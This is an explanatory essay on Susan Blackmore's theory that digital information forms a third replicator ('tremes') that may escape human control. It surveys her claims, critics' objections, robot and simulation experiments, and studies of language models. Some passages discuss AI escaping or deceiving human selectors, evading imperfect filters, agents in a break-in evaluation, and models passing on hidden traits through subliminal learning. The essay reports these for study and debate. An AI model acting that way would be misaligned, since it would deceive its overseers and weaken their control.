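# Susan Blackmore on whether technological replicators will escape human control

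## What Blackmore has said about machine replicators, from 2008 to the present

Susan Blackmore, a British psychologist, argues that digital information has begun to evolve on its own. Machines now copy it, alter it and select among the results, she says, and evolution follows wherever those three things happen together, whether or not the outcome suits the people who built the machines. She calls this information a third replicator, after genes and memes, and now uses the word "treme" for it, which she spelled "teme" until about 2014.

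Blackmore studied psychology and physiology at Oxford and earned her doctorate at Surrey. According to her *Short Bio*, she first researched telepathy and out-of-body experiences, found no convincing evidence for the paranormal, and turned to consciousness. Her main book on cultural evolution is *The Meme Machine* (1999). She is a visiting professor at the University of Plymouth, according to her home page.

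### Replicators, memes and the word "selfish"

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized the term "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A replicator is information that is copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. Genes are the standard example. An animal is a vehicle, a body that genes build and that helps them reach the next generation, but the animal itself is not copied.

In her TED talk *Memes and "temes"* (2008), Blackmore summarised Darwin's argument. If creatures vary, nearly all of them die, and the few survivors pass on whatever helped them survive, then the offspring must be better suited to their circumstances than their parents were. She told the audience that "must" was her favourite word in the argument. Universal Darwinism extends the argument beyond living things. It is the principle that any information will evolve if something copies it with variation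 and selection, whatever the information is made of.

Dawkins's second example of a replicator was the meme, a word he shortened from the Greek "mimeme". Blackmore sticks to his first definition, "that which is imitated", and warns against using "meme" to mean "idea". Skills, songs, stories and earrings all count as memes if one person copied them from another. Her comic example at TED was the folded end of the toilet roll in hotel bathrooms, which she had also photographed in a tent at a jungle camp in Assam. The fold is of almost no use to anyone, but it spreads because people copy it.

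In this vocabulary, information is "selfish" if it spreads whenever it can, whatever the consequences for anyone else. The word does not imply that information has wishes. Blackmore said at TED that when she speaks of memes "trying" to spread, the verb is in inverted commas, but she has sometimes gone further. *Memelab*, her online diary of a discussion group she has hosted since 1998, includes an argument from July 2023 in which the roboticist Alan Winfield maintained that replicators are not agents and she said that they are. Owen Holland, another member, suggested "appearance of agency" as a compromise. The definition of a replicator, on its own, supports only Holland's version.

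### "Nearly there": 2005 to 2010

In 2005 Blackmore still counted two replicators. Her conference abstract *The Evolution of Meme Machines* (2005) lists computers, web servers and the Internet alongside printing presses and telephones as newer machines for copying memes. By July 2007 she was describing a third replicator to Memelab. An invitation to write a book chapter about culture in the cosmos had led her to speculate about what the idea meant for other planets. She had devised an alternative to the Drake equation, the astronomer Frank Drake's formula for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that might communicate with us.

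She took both to TED in February 2008. Her version of the equation, which she gave in words, comes to this:

N = P × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

N is the number of communicating civilisations and P the number of planets in the galaxy. The three fractions are the share of planets that get a first replicator, the share of those that get a second, and the share of those that get a third. She assigned no values to any of the terms. She argued that only a planet with a third replicator would send out signals or probes, and that each new replicator is dangerous enough to kill off the species that released it. That would explain why we have not heard from other civilisations.

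Blackmore said that writing had moved the storage of memes onto clay tablets some 5,000 years ago, but that "true temes" require the copying, variation and selection all to happen outside humans. She judged that "we're nearly there". In the same talk, however, she introduced "teme" simply as a new word for technological memes, and she described temes in this looser sense as already using people to turn the planet's resources into more computers. A listener could fairly have concluded either that temes had taken over the Internet or that none existed yet.

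Blackmore ended the talk by saying "I have no idea" whether humanity would come through, but she saw two possibilities. In one, implants and drugs merge people with their technology. She thought this was already beginning, and that it suited temes because people reproduce and computers do not. In the other, machines build copies of themselves and carry on even if the climate becomes too unstable for human life. She thought this was still some way off, though talks earlier that day by Craig Venter and Paul Rothemund had made it look closer. In her written summary, *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, she concluded that for anything of our civilisation to last, either people must survive the damage to the environment or self-replicating machines must arrive first.

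Machines cross the first threshold when they copy, vary and select information without us, and the second when they also build more machines. In *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines* (2009), an answer to the annual question of the website Edge, Blackmore wrote that techno-memes were "gearing up to take control", and that crossing the second threshold would change everything. Until then, she wrote, they would depend on people as "first stage copying machinery". *The Third Replicator*, her article for *New Scientist* later that year, was about the first threshold. In it she wrote of witnessing "the birth of a third evolutionary process".

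She became more exact in August 2010, under questioning. Blackmore's essay *Temes* appeared in the *New York Times* and on a website of the National Humanities Center, an American research institute, where she answered readers' comments at length. The essay itself was bold, deliberately so: she told readers that she was putting her case in its strongest form. Computers linked through the Internet were "beginning to carry out all three" processes, she wrote, though people still did most of the varying and selecting. Then Winfield, in the comments, asked for a proper definition. She admitted that she had never given one, and offered two:

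- "information copied, varied and selected by machine"
- "the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select digital information"

Neither wording counts people as machines. The two differ in the word "digital". Winfield had robots that imitated one another's behaviour, and their movements and sounds would qualify under the first wording but not the second. Blackmore leaned towards including them but left the question open and asked Winfield what he thought.

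Under these definitions, nearly everything on the Internet was still a meme, because people had written, photographed or composed it and other people chose what to pass on. When one reader described the joy of digging through search results and Wikipedia, Blackmore asked him whether temes were involved at all, since he was doing the choosing. She guessed that the amount of information that machines alone copied, varied and selected was "tiny but growing". She looked for its beginnings in search engines, automatically generated spam sites, some anti-spam processes, free-roaming bots, and worms and viruses that their makers had abandoned. She had no figures and asked for any expert who could supply them.

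Another reader, Hans-Cees Speel, asked why this needed a new name. He argued that institutions also escape the intentions of the people in them, yet nobody puts institutional memes in a separate category. Blackmore replied that she had puzzled over the question for years. She sensed that there was something new, but "logic found no reason why" until she went back to first principles and asked what was doing the copying, varying and selecting. In her view, as long as people do any of the three, the information consists of memes, however far it escapes their control. She added that the idea's value would depend on whether it led to useful, testable predictions.

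The 2010 exchange also shows what she means by control. A reader suggested that merging with technology would put people in direct charge of evolution. Blackmore answered, "You cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside." She allowed that people would affect the process, as they already affect biological evolution through genetic engineering. Losing control, in her sense, therefore means being unable to steer the evolution of the whole system, even if people can switch off any particular machine. She made this claim when she thought the new replicator barely existed.

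### From "teme" to "treme"

Blackmore had trouble naming technological replicators from the start. At TED she proposed "techno-memes or temes", and in a July 2009 *New Scientist* piece she asked for help finding a better name. At Memelab in February 2012, Dawkins suggested "thremes", for the third replicator, but it did not catch on. Blackmore used "tremes" in her abstract for a Cologne conference, *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness* (2014). In an undated note on her memetics page, she said she had had so much trouble with "temes" that she was trying "tremes" instead. In the Outlands Community's *Ten Questions for Sue Blackmore* (2018), she likewise said she had added the "r" to avoid confusion.

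Blackmore's own summaries obscure the change from "temes" to "tremes". On the page *Tremes*, which collects her work on the subject, she writes that she called the digital replicators "tremes" in her 2008 lecture, but the transcript has "temes" throughout. The *Memelab* diary entry for August 2007 describes Winfield's robots as "true teme machines", half a year before the TED talk, but Blackmore wrote up at least some of the diary in 2021, so the wording may be later than the meeting.

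The entry for November 2014 is harder to interpret. After a weekend at Winfield's house, Blackmore wondered which of two transitions deserved the new name: the point at which tremes escape from human control, or the appearance of something like a germ line, the protected master copy that lets DNA pass down the generations while bodies die. In a note added in 2021, she remarked with interest that in 2014 she had not yet decided to reserve "third replicator" for information that machines copy, vary and select. But she had published that criterion in 2010 and stated it aloud in 2008. Most likely she reopened a question she had settled and later forgot her first answer. Either way, the record does not show a criterion that was set first and then met by a growing body of evidence.

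### From "I do not know" to "beyond our control"

The Cologne abstract also contains her plainest statement of doubt. Blackmore wrote that machines "could and already do" copy, store, vary and select digital information without us. Two sentences later she asked whether any information yet goes through all of these processes with no human intervention, and answered, "I do not know." The two answers are consistent if machines were already carrying out each process somewhere, but no single body of information was known to go through all of them without human help. This was more cautious than her 2010 guess that a small but real amount of information did.

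She added that if such information existed, "by definition" we would not know about it. It would be "dark information", detectable only through its use of energy and computing resources. But this does not follow from the definition, which requires only that people take no part in the copying, varying and selecting. People can still observe the process, as Winfield did when he filmed his robots. A treme that nobody can observe would be a special case, and a convenient one for the theory, because failing to find any would not be evidence against it.

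Eleven months later, Blackmore no longer expressed that doubt. In a September 2015 *Guardian* article, which Adom Online reproduced as *It's too late to give machines ethics*, she suggested that the third replicator was "already here". She called it "techno-memes, or temes", returning to the old name a year after adopting the new one, and wrote that she believed temes were "already evolving way beyond our control".

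The reason she changed her mind is hard to find. Her main example was Google, but search engines had already headed her list in 2010, when she treated them as only a beginning. She added that other software can also query Google, copy what it selects and pass the result to further programs, so no person needs to be at either end. This is a fair point, and it brings the example closer to her definition. But it doesn't show how much information travels this way, or whether the variants that spread do so because of their own features, which were the gaps she had identified herself.

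In 2015 Blackmore reached much the same conclusion about control as before, but for a new reason. In 2010 she had argued that nobody can steer a vast process from inside it. In *The Next Replicator* (2015), another Edge answer, she asked whether we will control these machines and replied "No", because people want what the machines give them too much to keep their independence. She made the same point in the Cologne abstract, where she wrote that we will probably be unable to resist the demand for more energy and hardware without giving up technologies we love. This claim is weaker than the 2010 one because it describes people who could refuse but won't. In the *Guardian* she then returned to the stronger claim, writing that nobody can give human values to a massive system of evolving information, since such a system cannot care.

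She did not say in any of these pieces that machines had crossed the second threshold. In 2015, machines still relied on people to build and power them, and she compared our future role to that of the mitochondrion, a once free-living bacterium that now supplies energy inside our cells.

### Since 2018

Blackmore lectured on tremes in Australia and the Netherlands in October 2018. In her abstract for the Melbourne lecture, *Memes and tremes from biology to the future of AI* (2018), she wrote that she believed the change was already happening and that she would end with "speculation" that tremes were "already emerging". The Royal Society of Victoria's report on the lecture, *Memes and Tremes*, is firmer, stating that digital information needs machines to copy, vary and select it independently of humans, "and this is now a reality".

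The examples in the report do not quite support that claim. One is the software Amazon and Google use to filter, vary and select advertisements to match a user's history. But that history records what the person looked at and bought, so the selection still depends partly on human taste. The other is a pair of Facebook programs that developed their own language before being switched off. They might show machines varying and copying something, but they are poor evidence that anything has escaped human control.

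By the 2020s Blackmore had mostly stopped expressing doubt about whether tremes exist. On her page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, beside the entry for an April 2021 article in *Commonweal* magazine, she highlights a line about artificial intelligence "already evolving of its own accord, for its own sake". She opened the Memelab weekend in July 2023, when public alarm about uncontrollable AI was high, by telling the group that a third replicator means AI is evolving for its own sake and not for ours.

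She also applied the idea there to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The *Memelab* entry only lists topics: tremes selecting machine-generated data, where the variation comes from, competition for resources, and whether people could intervene in any of it. The last topic is notable because she had answered "No" in 2015. The next morning Holland explained to the group how the models work, and argued that people curate them and that the models do not learn. If he was right, people were still doing much of the selecting, and by Blackmore's test a language model of 2023 would have been handling memes.

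Two months later she made the case to general readers again in *The new evolution* (2023), a one-page article for *New Scientist*. Like the TED talk, it starts from Dawkins's replicators and the selfishness of genes and memes. It is the most recent item on her *Tremes* page. Judging by her list, *Conference Papers, Lectures, Workshops and Retreats*, her talks since then have been about consciousness. They include a panel at a conference on AI and sentience in Crete in July 2025 and a seminar in Oxford in January 2026 on why people are deluded about consciousness. The list also includes a stage appearance with Dawkins in Bristol on 6 June 2026, part of a tour called "Genes and the Meaning of Life".

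## The argument from evolution and the objections to it

Blackmore's examples of tremes have usually been weaker than her conclusions. Her case rests mainly on an argument about evolution, which has hardly changed since 2008. She never numbered the steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. If something copies information with variation and selection, that information will evolve. Nobody has to design or plan the result.
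2. Genes built an animal that could imitate, and that animal became the copying machinery for a second replicator, memes.
3. Memes in turn led to computers, which are becoming the copying machinery for a third replicator.
4. Replicators spread whenever they can, regardless of who benefits.
5. People therefore cannot set the values of the whole system, or control it from inside.

Steps 2 and 3 follow the same pattern. Blackmore stated the general rule in 2010: "The vehicle of one replicator becomes the replication machinery for the next." The resemblance persuaded her that the new process deserved a new name. But one earlier case is weak support for a rule, and some prominent researchers on cultural evolution reject even that case. Blackmore acknowledged this disagreement, citing Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who wrote that "cultural variants are not replicators".

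### What she means by escape

In 2010, one reader attributed Blackmore's worries to a childish fear of machines running amok. She answered that she was describing "vast and powerful distributed processes", so her argument doesn't require any machine to turn on its owner. People write software, upload videos and buy phones for their own reasons, and together these actions make the system grow. In her 2015 essay for Edge, Blackmore added that programmers now write programs that write further programs, which no human can follow, and that we "keep on willingly feeding" all this.

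In the 2008 talk, Blackmore described both merging with technology and machines replicating alone as ways of "pulling through", but only the first includes us, since the survivor in the second would be the third replicator.

Blackmore later preferred the comparison with mitochondria. In her 2014 version, given in Cologne, people would go on living human lives and building better machines, while the thinking went on beyond their understanding. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes research on a similar idea, whether humans and AI could evolve into a single "evolutionary individual", much as simpler cells once combined into complex ones. The parallel is imperfect because mitochondria are inherited inside their host's cells, so they and the host share a fate. People and computers still reproduce separately, and the machines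 might one day have another source of power.

Blackmore thinks consciousness makes no difference to how replicators evolve, because evolution depends on what people or machines copy, whether or not they are aware of copying it. She regards the conscious self as a story that the brain constructs about itself. Machines might construct such a story too, but she thinks it would be a by-product of their evolution and would not steer it. She also denies that human designers stand outside the evolutionary process, because she regards original ideas as recombinations of old memes.

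### How much selection guarantees

A small calculation, not Blackmore's own, illustrates the force and limits of the first step. Two variants of a program start in equal numbers, and computers copy variant A 10% more often than variant B in each round. After 100 rounds, A outnumbers B by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800 to 1, even if A is of no use to anyone.

Now suppose that people delete 10% of A's copies in each round and leave B alone. A's relative rate becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and after 100 rounds there are about 37% as many copies of A as of B. Selection favors copying in both cases, but whoever controls the deletions can reverse the result. Deleting just over 9% of A's copies in each round is enough to cancel its advantage.

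Blackmore's "must" also needs qualifying. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out a standard result, the Price equation, that shows how far the guarantee reaches. If f is the rate at which a type reproduces, then from one generation to the next:

change in average f = (variance of f ÷ average f) + (average difference in f between offspring and their parents)

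The average in the last term gives more weight to parents with more offspring. The first term is the effect of selection, which is never negative, and the second is the effect of mutation, which can be. In the first round of the illustration, before anyone deletes anything, selection adds about 0.0024 to the average rate. Copying errors that lowered the average by 0.003 would more than undo that gain. So a population with copying, variation and selection will generally change, but it won't necessarily become better at spreading, let alone produce the "design" that Blackmore promised her audience.

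Another objection is that digital copying may not supply the variation that evolution needs. A sympathetic reader pointed out in 2010 that machines copy almost perfectly and that a program with errors in it will not run. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because these viruses differ in how well they spread but do not mutate. Accuracy alone cannot be the obstacle, since complex cells evolve even though Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate for them below one in ten billion per base pair of DNA. The bigger problem is that random changes to a program usually break it.

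Blackmore answered that machines can vary information without making mistakes, and she pointed to programs that recombined old texts into new essays and poems. Her answer is much better now than it was in 2010, because AI systems write software. But variation by design also weakens the argument from evolution. Harris models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Without further assumptions, fitness in his model need not rise and can even shrink towards zero. He proves that it reaches the highest available value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, but neither condition follows from copying, variation and selection alone.

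### Whether it is a third replicator

Hans-Cees Speel objected that institutions also get out of hand. Blackmore replied that institutions still consist of memes, but that settles only what to call them. Speel's objection is stronger than her reply allowed, because if people can lose control of an institution while doing all the copying, varying and selecting themselves, then loss of control does not require a third replicator. Even if a third replicator exists, that alone would not show that anyone had lost control.

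Besides the missing definition, Alan Winfield objected that no technological phenomenon yet had enough power and autonomy to need a word like "meme", whereas culture had existed long before Dawkins named its units. He considered the indexes that search engines build for their own use as a possible example, but thought that those of Google, Facebook and Wikipedia might be as alien to one another as to us. Even with her two definitions, Blackmore had no way to measure how much information met them.

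Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest what such a measure might involve. Assessors would ask whether an AI system can start new copies of itself, pass on its memory or code, modify what it passes on, face selection among the variants, and act on the outside world. Rana and Singh summarize these criteria in the question "Can this system become a lineage?" That question would also serve Blackmore's purposes, and assessors could answer it for one system at a time.

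Andrew Atkinson asked whether temes were just the phenotypes of memes, their products in the way that bodies are products of genes. He argued that culture, rather than the iPhone itself, passes an iPhone on to the next generation. He also thought it "a little unfair on the book" to call books selfish because people wrote things down in them. Blackmore agreed that computers could be called the vehicles or even the phenotypes of memes, but she reserved "teme" for what computers themselves copy, vary and select. This answers the conceptual point well, but her argument then depends on whether computers do this.

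William Benzon wrote that temes would need machines that operated with a good deal of autonomy, and that it was not clear any such machines existed. As a thought experiment, he offered a 1980 NASA proposal for a self-replicating lunar factory. Blackmore liked the example but noted that it left human beings in overall control, adding, "I doubt this will now be possible." Her reply was a prediction, whereas Benzon had asked about the present. The NESS's *Memes and the Singularity* (2009) had raised much the same doubt the year before. It argued that people still provide the context and the use even when one program passes search results to another, and that it might be possible to tell only in retrospect when machines had become autonomous enough.

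The philosopher John Wilkins, once a firm meme enthusiast, objected to the whole idea of replicators. In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009), he recalled seeing a test tube of pure DNA that did not replicate at all, because DNA needs a cell and the cell needs an environment. He argued that evolution instead requires reproducers, material things that produce offspring resembling themselves. A reproducer may contain a digital code, as cells do, but in his view most of culture has none. When someone copies the wearing of a baseball cap backwards, for example, no code specifies how many degrees count as "backwards".

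Blackmore has replied to objections of this kind that some memes are discrete and form lineages even if others do not. The objection about digital codes has little force for computer files, and Wilkins accepted that if people make reproducers, they will evolve. His criticism casts doubt on calling technology a "third" replicator. If every new species is a new reproducer, evolving software would be one more case among millions, and the upheaval that followed human imitation would not help predict what comes next. He also points out that a program needs chips, electricity and other things to reproduce. People can intervene at each of these points.

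### Domestication

Even if digital information does evolve in the full sense, it need not escape the people who do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich make this argument against Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who expects natural selection to make AI systems selfish. It applies equally to the view of Blackmore, whom they thank for discussing the subject with them.

Boudry and Friederich start from the fact that the conditions for natural selection can be met regardless of who or what does the selecting. A breeder who puts down every dog that bites meets them, and so does a famine. The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction, which makes house cats a doubtful case, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that regain that control have "gone feral". By the same test, Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated so far, since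 GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

They also address the word "selfish". Breeders' taste is enough to explain the floppy ears of cocker spaniels, although it is correct, in the technical sense, to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by means of the ears. A lapdog's genes spread whenever they can, regardless of who benefits, but the owner is still in charge of the dog, so the last step of Blackmore's argument does not follow from the one before it.

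Blackmore could reply that, by her definition, information selected by people consists of memes, so a domesticated program was never a treme. But then her conclusion covers only information that people have stopped selecting, and her argument doesn't show how much of it there is. Her definition is also unclear about cases in which people and machines both shape the selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, AI agents rewrite their own code and a program tests the new versions on coding problems. Machines do the selecting, but people chose the tests, as Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

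Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Competition between companies also doesn't always give customers what they would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers and regulators punished accidents. They concede that AI is harder to make safe, since it has far more uses and engineers understand much less of how it works. Boudry's later essay mentions cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. He argues that human greed explains the harm without any need for selfish replicators. That seems right, but smokers also chose cigarettes. The domestication objection doesn't refute Blackmore's more modest claim of 2015, that people want what the machines offer too much to refuse it.

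Müller, Steels and Szathmáry resumed the argument in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring, because breeders selected for fur or milk, which did not weaken their control of the animals, whereas AI companies select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and, at greater length, in the essay on brooms. He noted that chess programs far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. But unlike skill at chess, skill with computers helps a program get round its operator. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an OpenAI evaluation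 in which about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at the company Hugging Face.

Müller and his co-authors also object that nobody is in central control. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy and modify it, and different users will select for different things. Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either, and that varied tastes make it less likely that everyone will breed the same monster. This is a fair point about the outcome, but it does not restore control in Blackmore's sense, because each breeder controls only a small part of the process.

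Imperfect filters are another problem. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares them to antibiotics, because imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever evades it. In the earlier illustration, if a version of variant A evades half of the deletions, its relative rate is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and after 100 rounds it leads B by about 82 to 1. Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. In *What Does AI Want?*, he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

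A filter can also fail while people remain nominally in charge of it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that testers will see only the outward behaviour of evolving AI and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders never saw the genes either. He and Friederich had argued earlier that an AI must already be selfish before it has a motive to deceive its selectors, so deception cannot explain how selfishness began. Harris's model avoids this objection because its AIs need no motives. If deceiving human judges adds to an AI's reproductive success on top of its real ability, selection favours both deception and ability. He suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead of relying on human judgement.

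Lo and Zhao come closest to testing Blackmore's picture of people who keep feeding the system. Some AIs in their model use resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. Helping humanity in general gives the helpful AIs no advantage, because their rivals also benefit from a more prosperous humanity. Helpful AIs gain an advantage only if people favour them when restoring AIs after a shared failure. Selection eliminates helpfulness if people judge it too inaccurately. It also does so, even if people judge perfectly, once the AIs become good enough at repairing themselves.

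People can therefore feed the machines and still keep control, provided that they feed them selectively. But judging which systems deserve it takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit, so people may leave the work to others. This is a more precise version of Blackmore's worry, and it does not depend on a third replicator. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AIs that cannot restore themselves also cannot drive the human population to zero, because they decline when people do. That protection is gone once they can recover without us. The point at which machines replicate themselves, which Blackmore treated as still distant in 2008, is therefore more important for control than the threshold she has spent most of her time on.

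## What robots, computer models and working AI systems show

Blackmore has offered a theory and examples, but not the test by prediction that she called for in 2010. Researchers, some of them regulars at Memelab, have built robots, simulations and chains of language models in which information passes from machine to machine. These systems can show whether machines do all of the copying, varying and selecting that her definition requires, and who decides what gets selected.

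### Robots that imitate one another

In *The Meme Machine*, Blackmore imagined a group of robots that could copy each other's actions. Alan Winfield and his colleagues later built such a group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and called the robots Copybots. Each is 7 cm across, with two wheels and a coloured skirt that lets the others see it.

*On Embodied Memetic Evolution and the Emergence of Behavioural Traditions in Robots* (Winfield and Erbas, 2011) describes how one robot learns from another. The performer lights its LEDs for 35 seconds to attract attention, then performs a short dance of turns and straight moves. The watcher follows the performer's skirt with its camera, works out the path from the skirt's apparent size and position, and stores the result as a list of turns and moves. Then the robots swap roles. Many copies contain errors because the robots cannot send each other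 their programs and must rely on low-resolution cameras.

Winfield and Erbas scored each copy by averaging its accuracy on the angles of the turns, the lengths of the moves and the number of moves. A perfect copy scores 1. In one trial, the first robot danced a triangle of three moves, and a second robot copied it as a dance of five. That copy scored 0.33 on the number of moves and 0.47 overall. The first robot then copied the new dance, a kind of figure of eight, with a score of 0.94. Soon the robots' memories held several near-identical figures of eight, and the dance came to dominate the trial. It did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment.

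How a robot chose its next dance strongly affected how much the dances changed. When robots always performed the dance they had learned last, a square became badly distorted within a few copies. When they favoured the dances they had seen most often, too little changed. Choosing at random from everything in memory gave the best balance, and Winfield and Erbas thank Blackmore for suggesting it.

Erbas, Bull and Winfield (2015), in *On the Evolution of Behaviours Through Embodied Imitation*, used random choice with four robots, two of which started with a triangle and two with a square. In all ten runs with unlimited memory, families of similar dances formed that the robots could copy more accurately than the rest. Copies of dances in these families averaged 0.82, compared with 0.77 for all copies. Dances that the robots copied well tended to lack very short moves, which the watching robots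 easily missed. In a run where each robot could remember only five dances, the descendants of one V-shaped dance came to fill 12 of the 20 places in memory.

The robots copied the dances, and their errors supplied the variation. It is harder to judge whether they also did any selecting. They were no more likely to pick an easily copied dance from memory than any other. Easily copied dances became common because their copies still resembled them, while copies of harder dances turned into different dances. If every copy counts as offspring, the Price equation attributes this trend to copying errors, and any effect of selection is due to chance. If only accurate copies count, the same trend is selection for being easy to copy.

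In her diary, Blackmore called the robots "true teme machines" because they had heredity, variation and selection, and because they operated outside human control. The claim about control is overstated. Nobody controlled the individual copies, but people chose the first dances and wrote the rule for picking later ones. Winfield also reassured Blackmore's readers in 2010 that the robots' batteries lasted only about an hour and a half.

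Blackmore doubts that the robots copy digital information, but her doubt applies only to what passes between them, because each robot stores what it has learned in digital form. The random choice of dances is a stronger reason to doubt that the dances are tremes.

By 2021 she and Winfield were presenting the robots as a model of how culture evolves. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) also proposed "Storybots", robots that would tell each other about actions they had simulated internally. One option was for a robot to retell the story its simulation rated most dangerous. A story's content would then affect how often robots copied it, although the designers would still have chosen danger as the criterion. Winfield has not drawn Blackmore's conclusion from this work. After a walk with him in 2015, she noted that he did not share her concern that tremes threaten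 human control over the future of AI.

### Two replicators at different speeds

In Blackmore's theory of memetic drive, a new replicator changes the creatures that copy it. People who are good at copying the memes that spread best gain status, survive better and attract mates, so genes that help them imitate become more common. Better imitators then spread more memes, and the process repeats. Blackmore used this to explain why human brains grew so large. Her account of tremes is similar, but in it people build and power better machines for copying information.

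Bull, Holland and Blackmore (2000), in *On Meme-Gene Coevolution*, examined part of the theory in a computer model. It contains two strings of 64 units, one string standing for genes and the other for memes, and each unit has two possible states. The fitness of a string is the average contribution of its units:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₆₄) ÷ 64

Each f depends on the unit's own state, on K other units in the same string and on C units in the other string. The program assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to every combination of these states. With K = 1 and C = 1, for example, each unit has 2³ = 8 combinations. In each generation the program flips one unit at random and keeps the change if it raises that string's fitness. A change that helps the memes can therefore harm the genes, which then have to adapt again.

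Bull and colleagues varied the number of meme generations per gene generation. Once C, the strength of the links between genes and memes, was above about 2, the genes' fitness began to fall even when memes evolved thirty times more slowly than genes. By the time memes evolved ten times faster than genes, genes with strong links to them did about as well as a random walk, with a fitness of about 0.5. Faster evolution helped the memes because they could improve many times before the genes changed again.

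The model supports memetic drive only indirectly, because neither string builds any copying machinery. In an extended version, the genes could veto meme changes that harmed them. When memes evolved quickly, the genes gained a lasting benefit only if the veto worked more than 70% of the time. To link this result to large brains, Bull and colleagues had to assume that a stronger veto requires a bigger brain.

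The model shows that a fast-changing partner can prevent a slower one from adapting, and that could well happen to laws and institutions that have to keep up with software. It can't show that software is a replicator, because it assumes two evolving populations from the start, and calling its strings memes and tremes would not change the results. Fitness in the model also doesn't measure human welfare. The 70% threshold comes from tables of random numbers, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for people vetting AI systems.

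The result does not hold in every setting of later versions of the model. In *On the Baldwin Effect under Coevolution* (2020), Bull found that a faster partner usually increased the damage from strong links when each string had 100 units, but made no notable difference when it had 20. He also added a crude form of learning by letting a species try out extra random changes before keeping one. In some of the larger and more tightly linked cases, enough learning cancelled the effect of the partner's speed. *Sex and Coevolution* (2019) reports a few settings, with 20 units and sexual reproduction on both sides, in which a faster partner raised the fitness of the slower species. People who can learn and change their institutions may therefore be less vulnerable than the genes in the 2000 model.

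A simulation of neural networks comes much closer to Blackmore's definition. In *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) filled a grid with small networks that sent each other messages of 30 binary digits, enough for about a billion different messages. Each network rated the messages in its memory, drew one according to the ratings and used it to generate a new message, with some randomness. Machines thus copied, varied and selected digital information. In the main experiments, networks were more likely to reproduce if others chose their messages more often, which is close to memetic drive.

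Under that rule, new messages kept appearing and the networks copied them accurately, in one case over 300,000 steps. Without the rule, a fixed set of messages took over. Guttenberg and Rosa then also had the networks learn to control a simulated two-legged walker. The messages were tremes by either of Blackmore's 2010 definitions, but they neither helped nor hindered the networks in learning this task.

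The result doesn't show that tremes are generally harmless. The part of each network that controlled the walker could not influence the messages, and Guttenberg and Rosa suspect that this limited the interaction. They also determined much of the selection themselves, by rewarding popular senders and building in a bias towards repeating messages. But the experiment does separate two claims that Blackmore tends to treat as one, that a third replicator exists and that it will exploit whatever copies it.

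### What passes between language models

Experiments with language models use systems much closer to the ones people rely on. Two lines of research are relevant to tremes, though neither was designed to test Blackmore's claim.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts down chains of language models. They started with 20 texts written by people and told each model in a chain to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They gave the result to the next model, for 50 steps. They repeated each chain five times and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

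The texts often ended up with properties that nobody could have predicted from a single step. Perez and colleagues looked for "attractors", values towards which chains move from different starting points. They fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

The attractor, the value that stays the same from start to finish, is I ÷ (1 − s). If, to use invented numbers, I = 0.08 and s = 0.2 for toxicity, the attractor is 0.1. A text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.26, and a second chain of the same length would lower it to about 0.13. In the real experiments, open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than restrictive ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length.

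Every text in a chain has exactly one successor, so no text spreads at the expense of another. The models copy and vary texts, but nothing is selected, and all of the change comes from how the models alter what they receive. The result can still look like evolution, because texts with different origins come to share the same features. People also influence where the chains go, through the instructions and the models' training. Perez and colleagues found that further training could move an attractor or change its strength. A growing resemblance among machine-written texts would therefore be poor evidence for tremes unless someone also showed that the texts that spread did so because of their own features.

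Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from another through something less visible than the content of a text. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method and investigate why it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a "student" model on the rest, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

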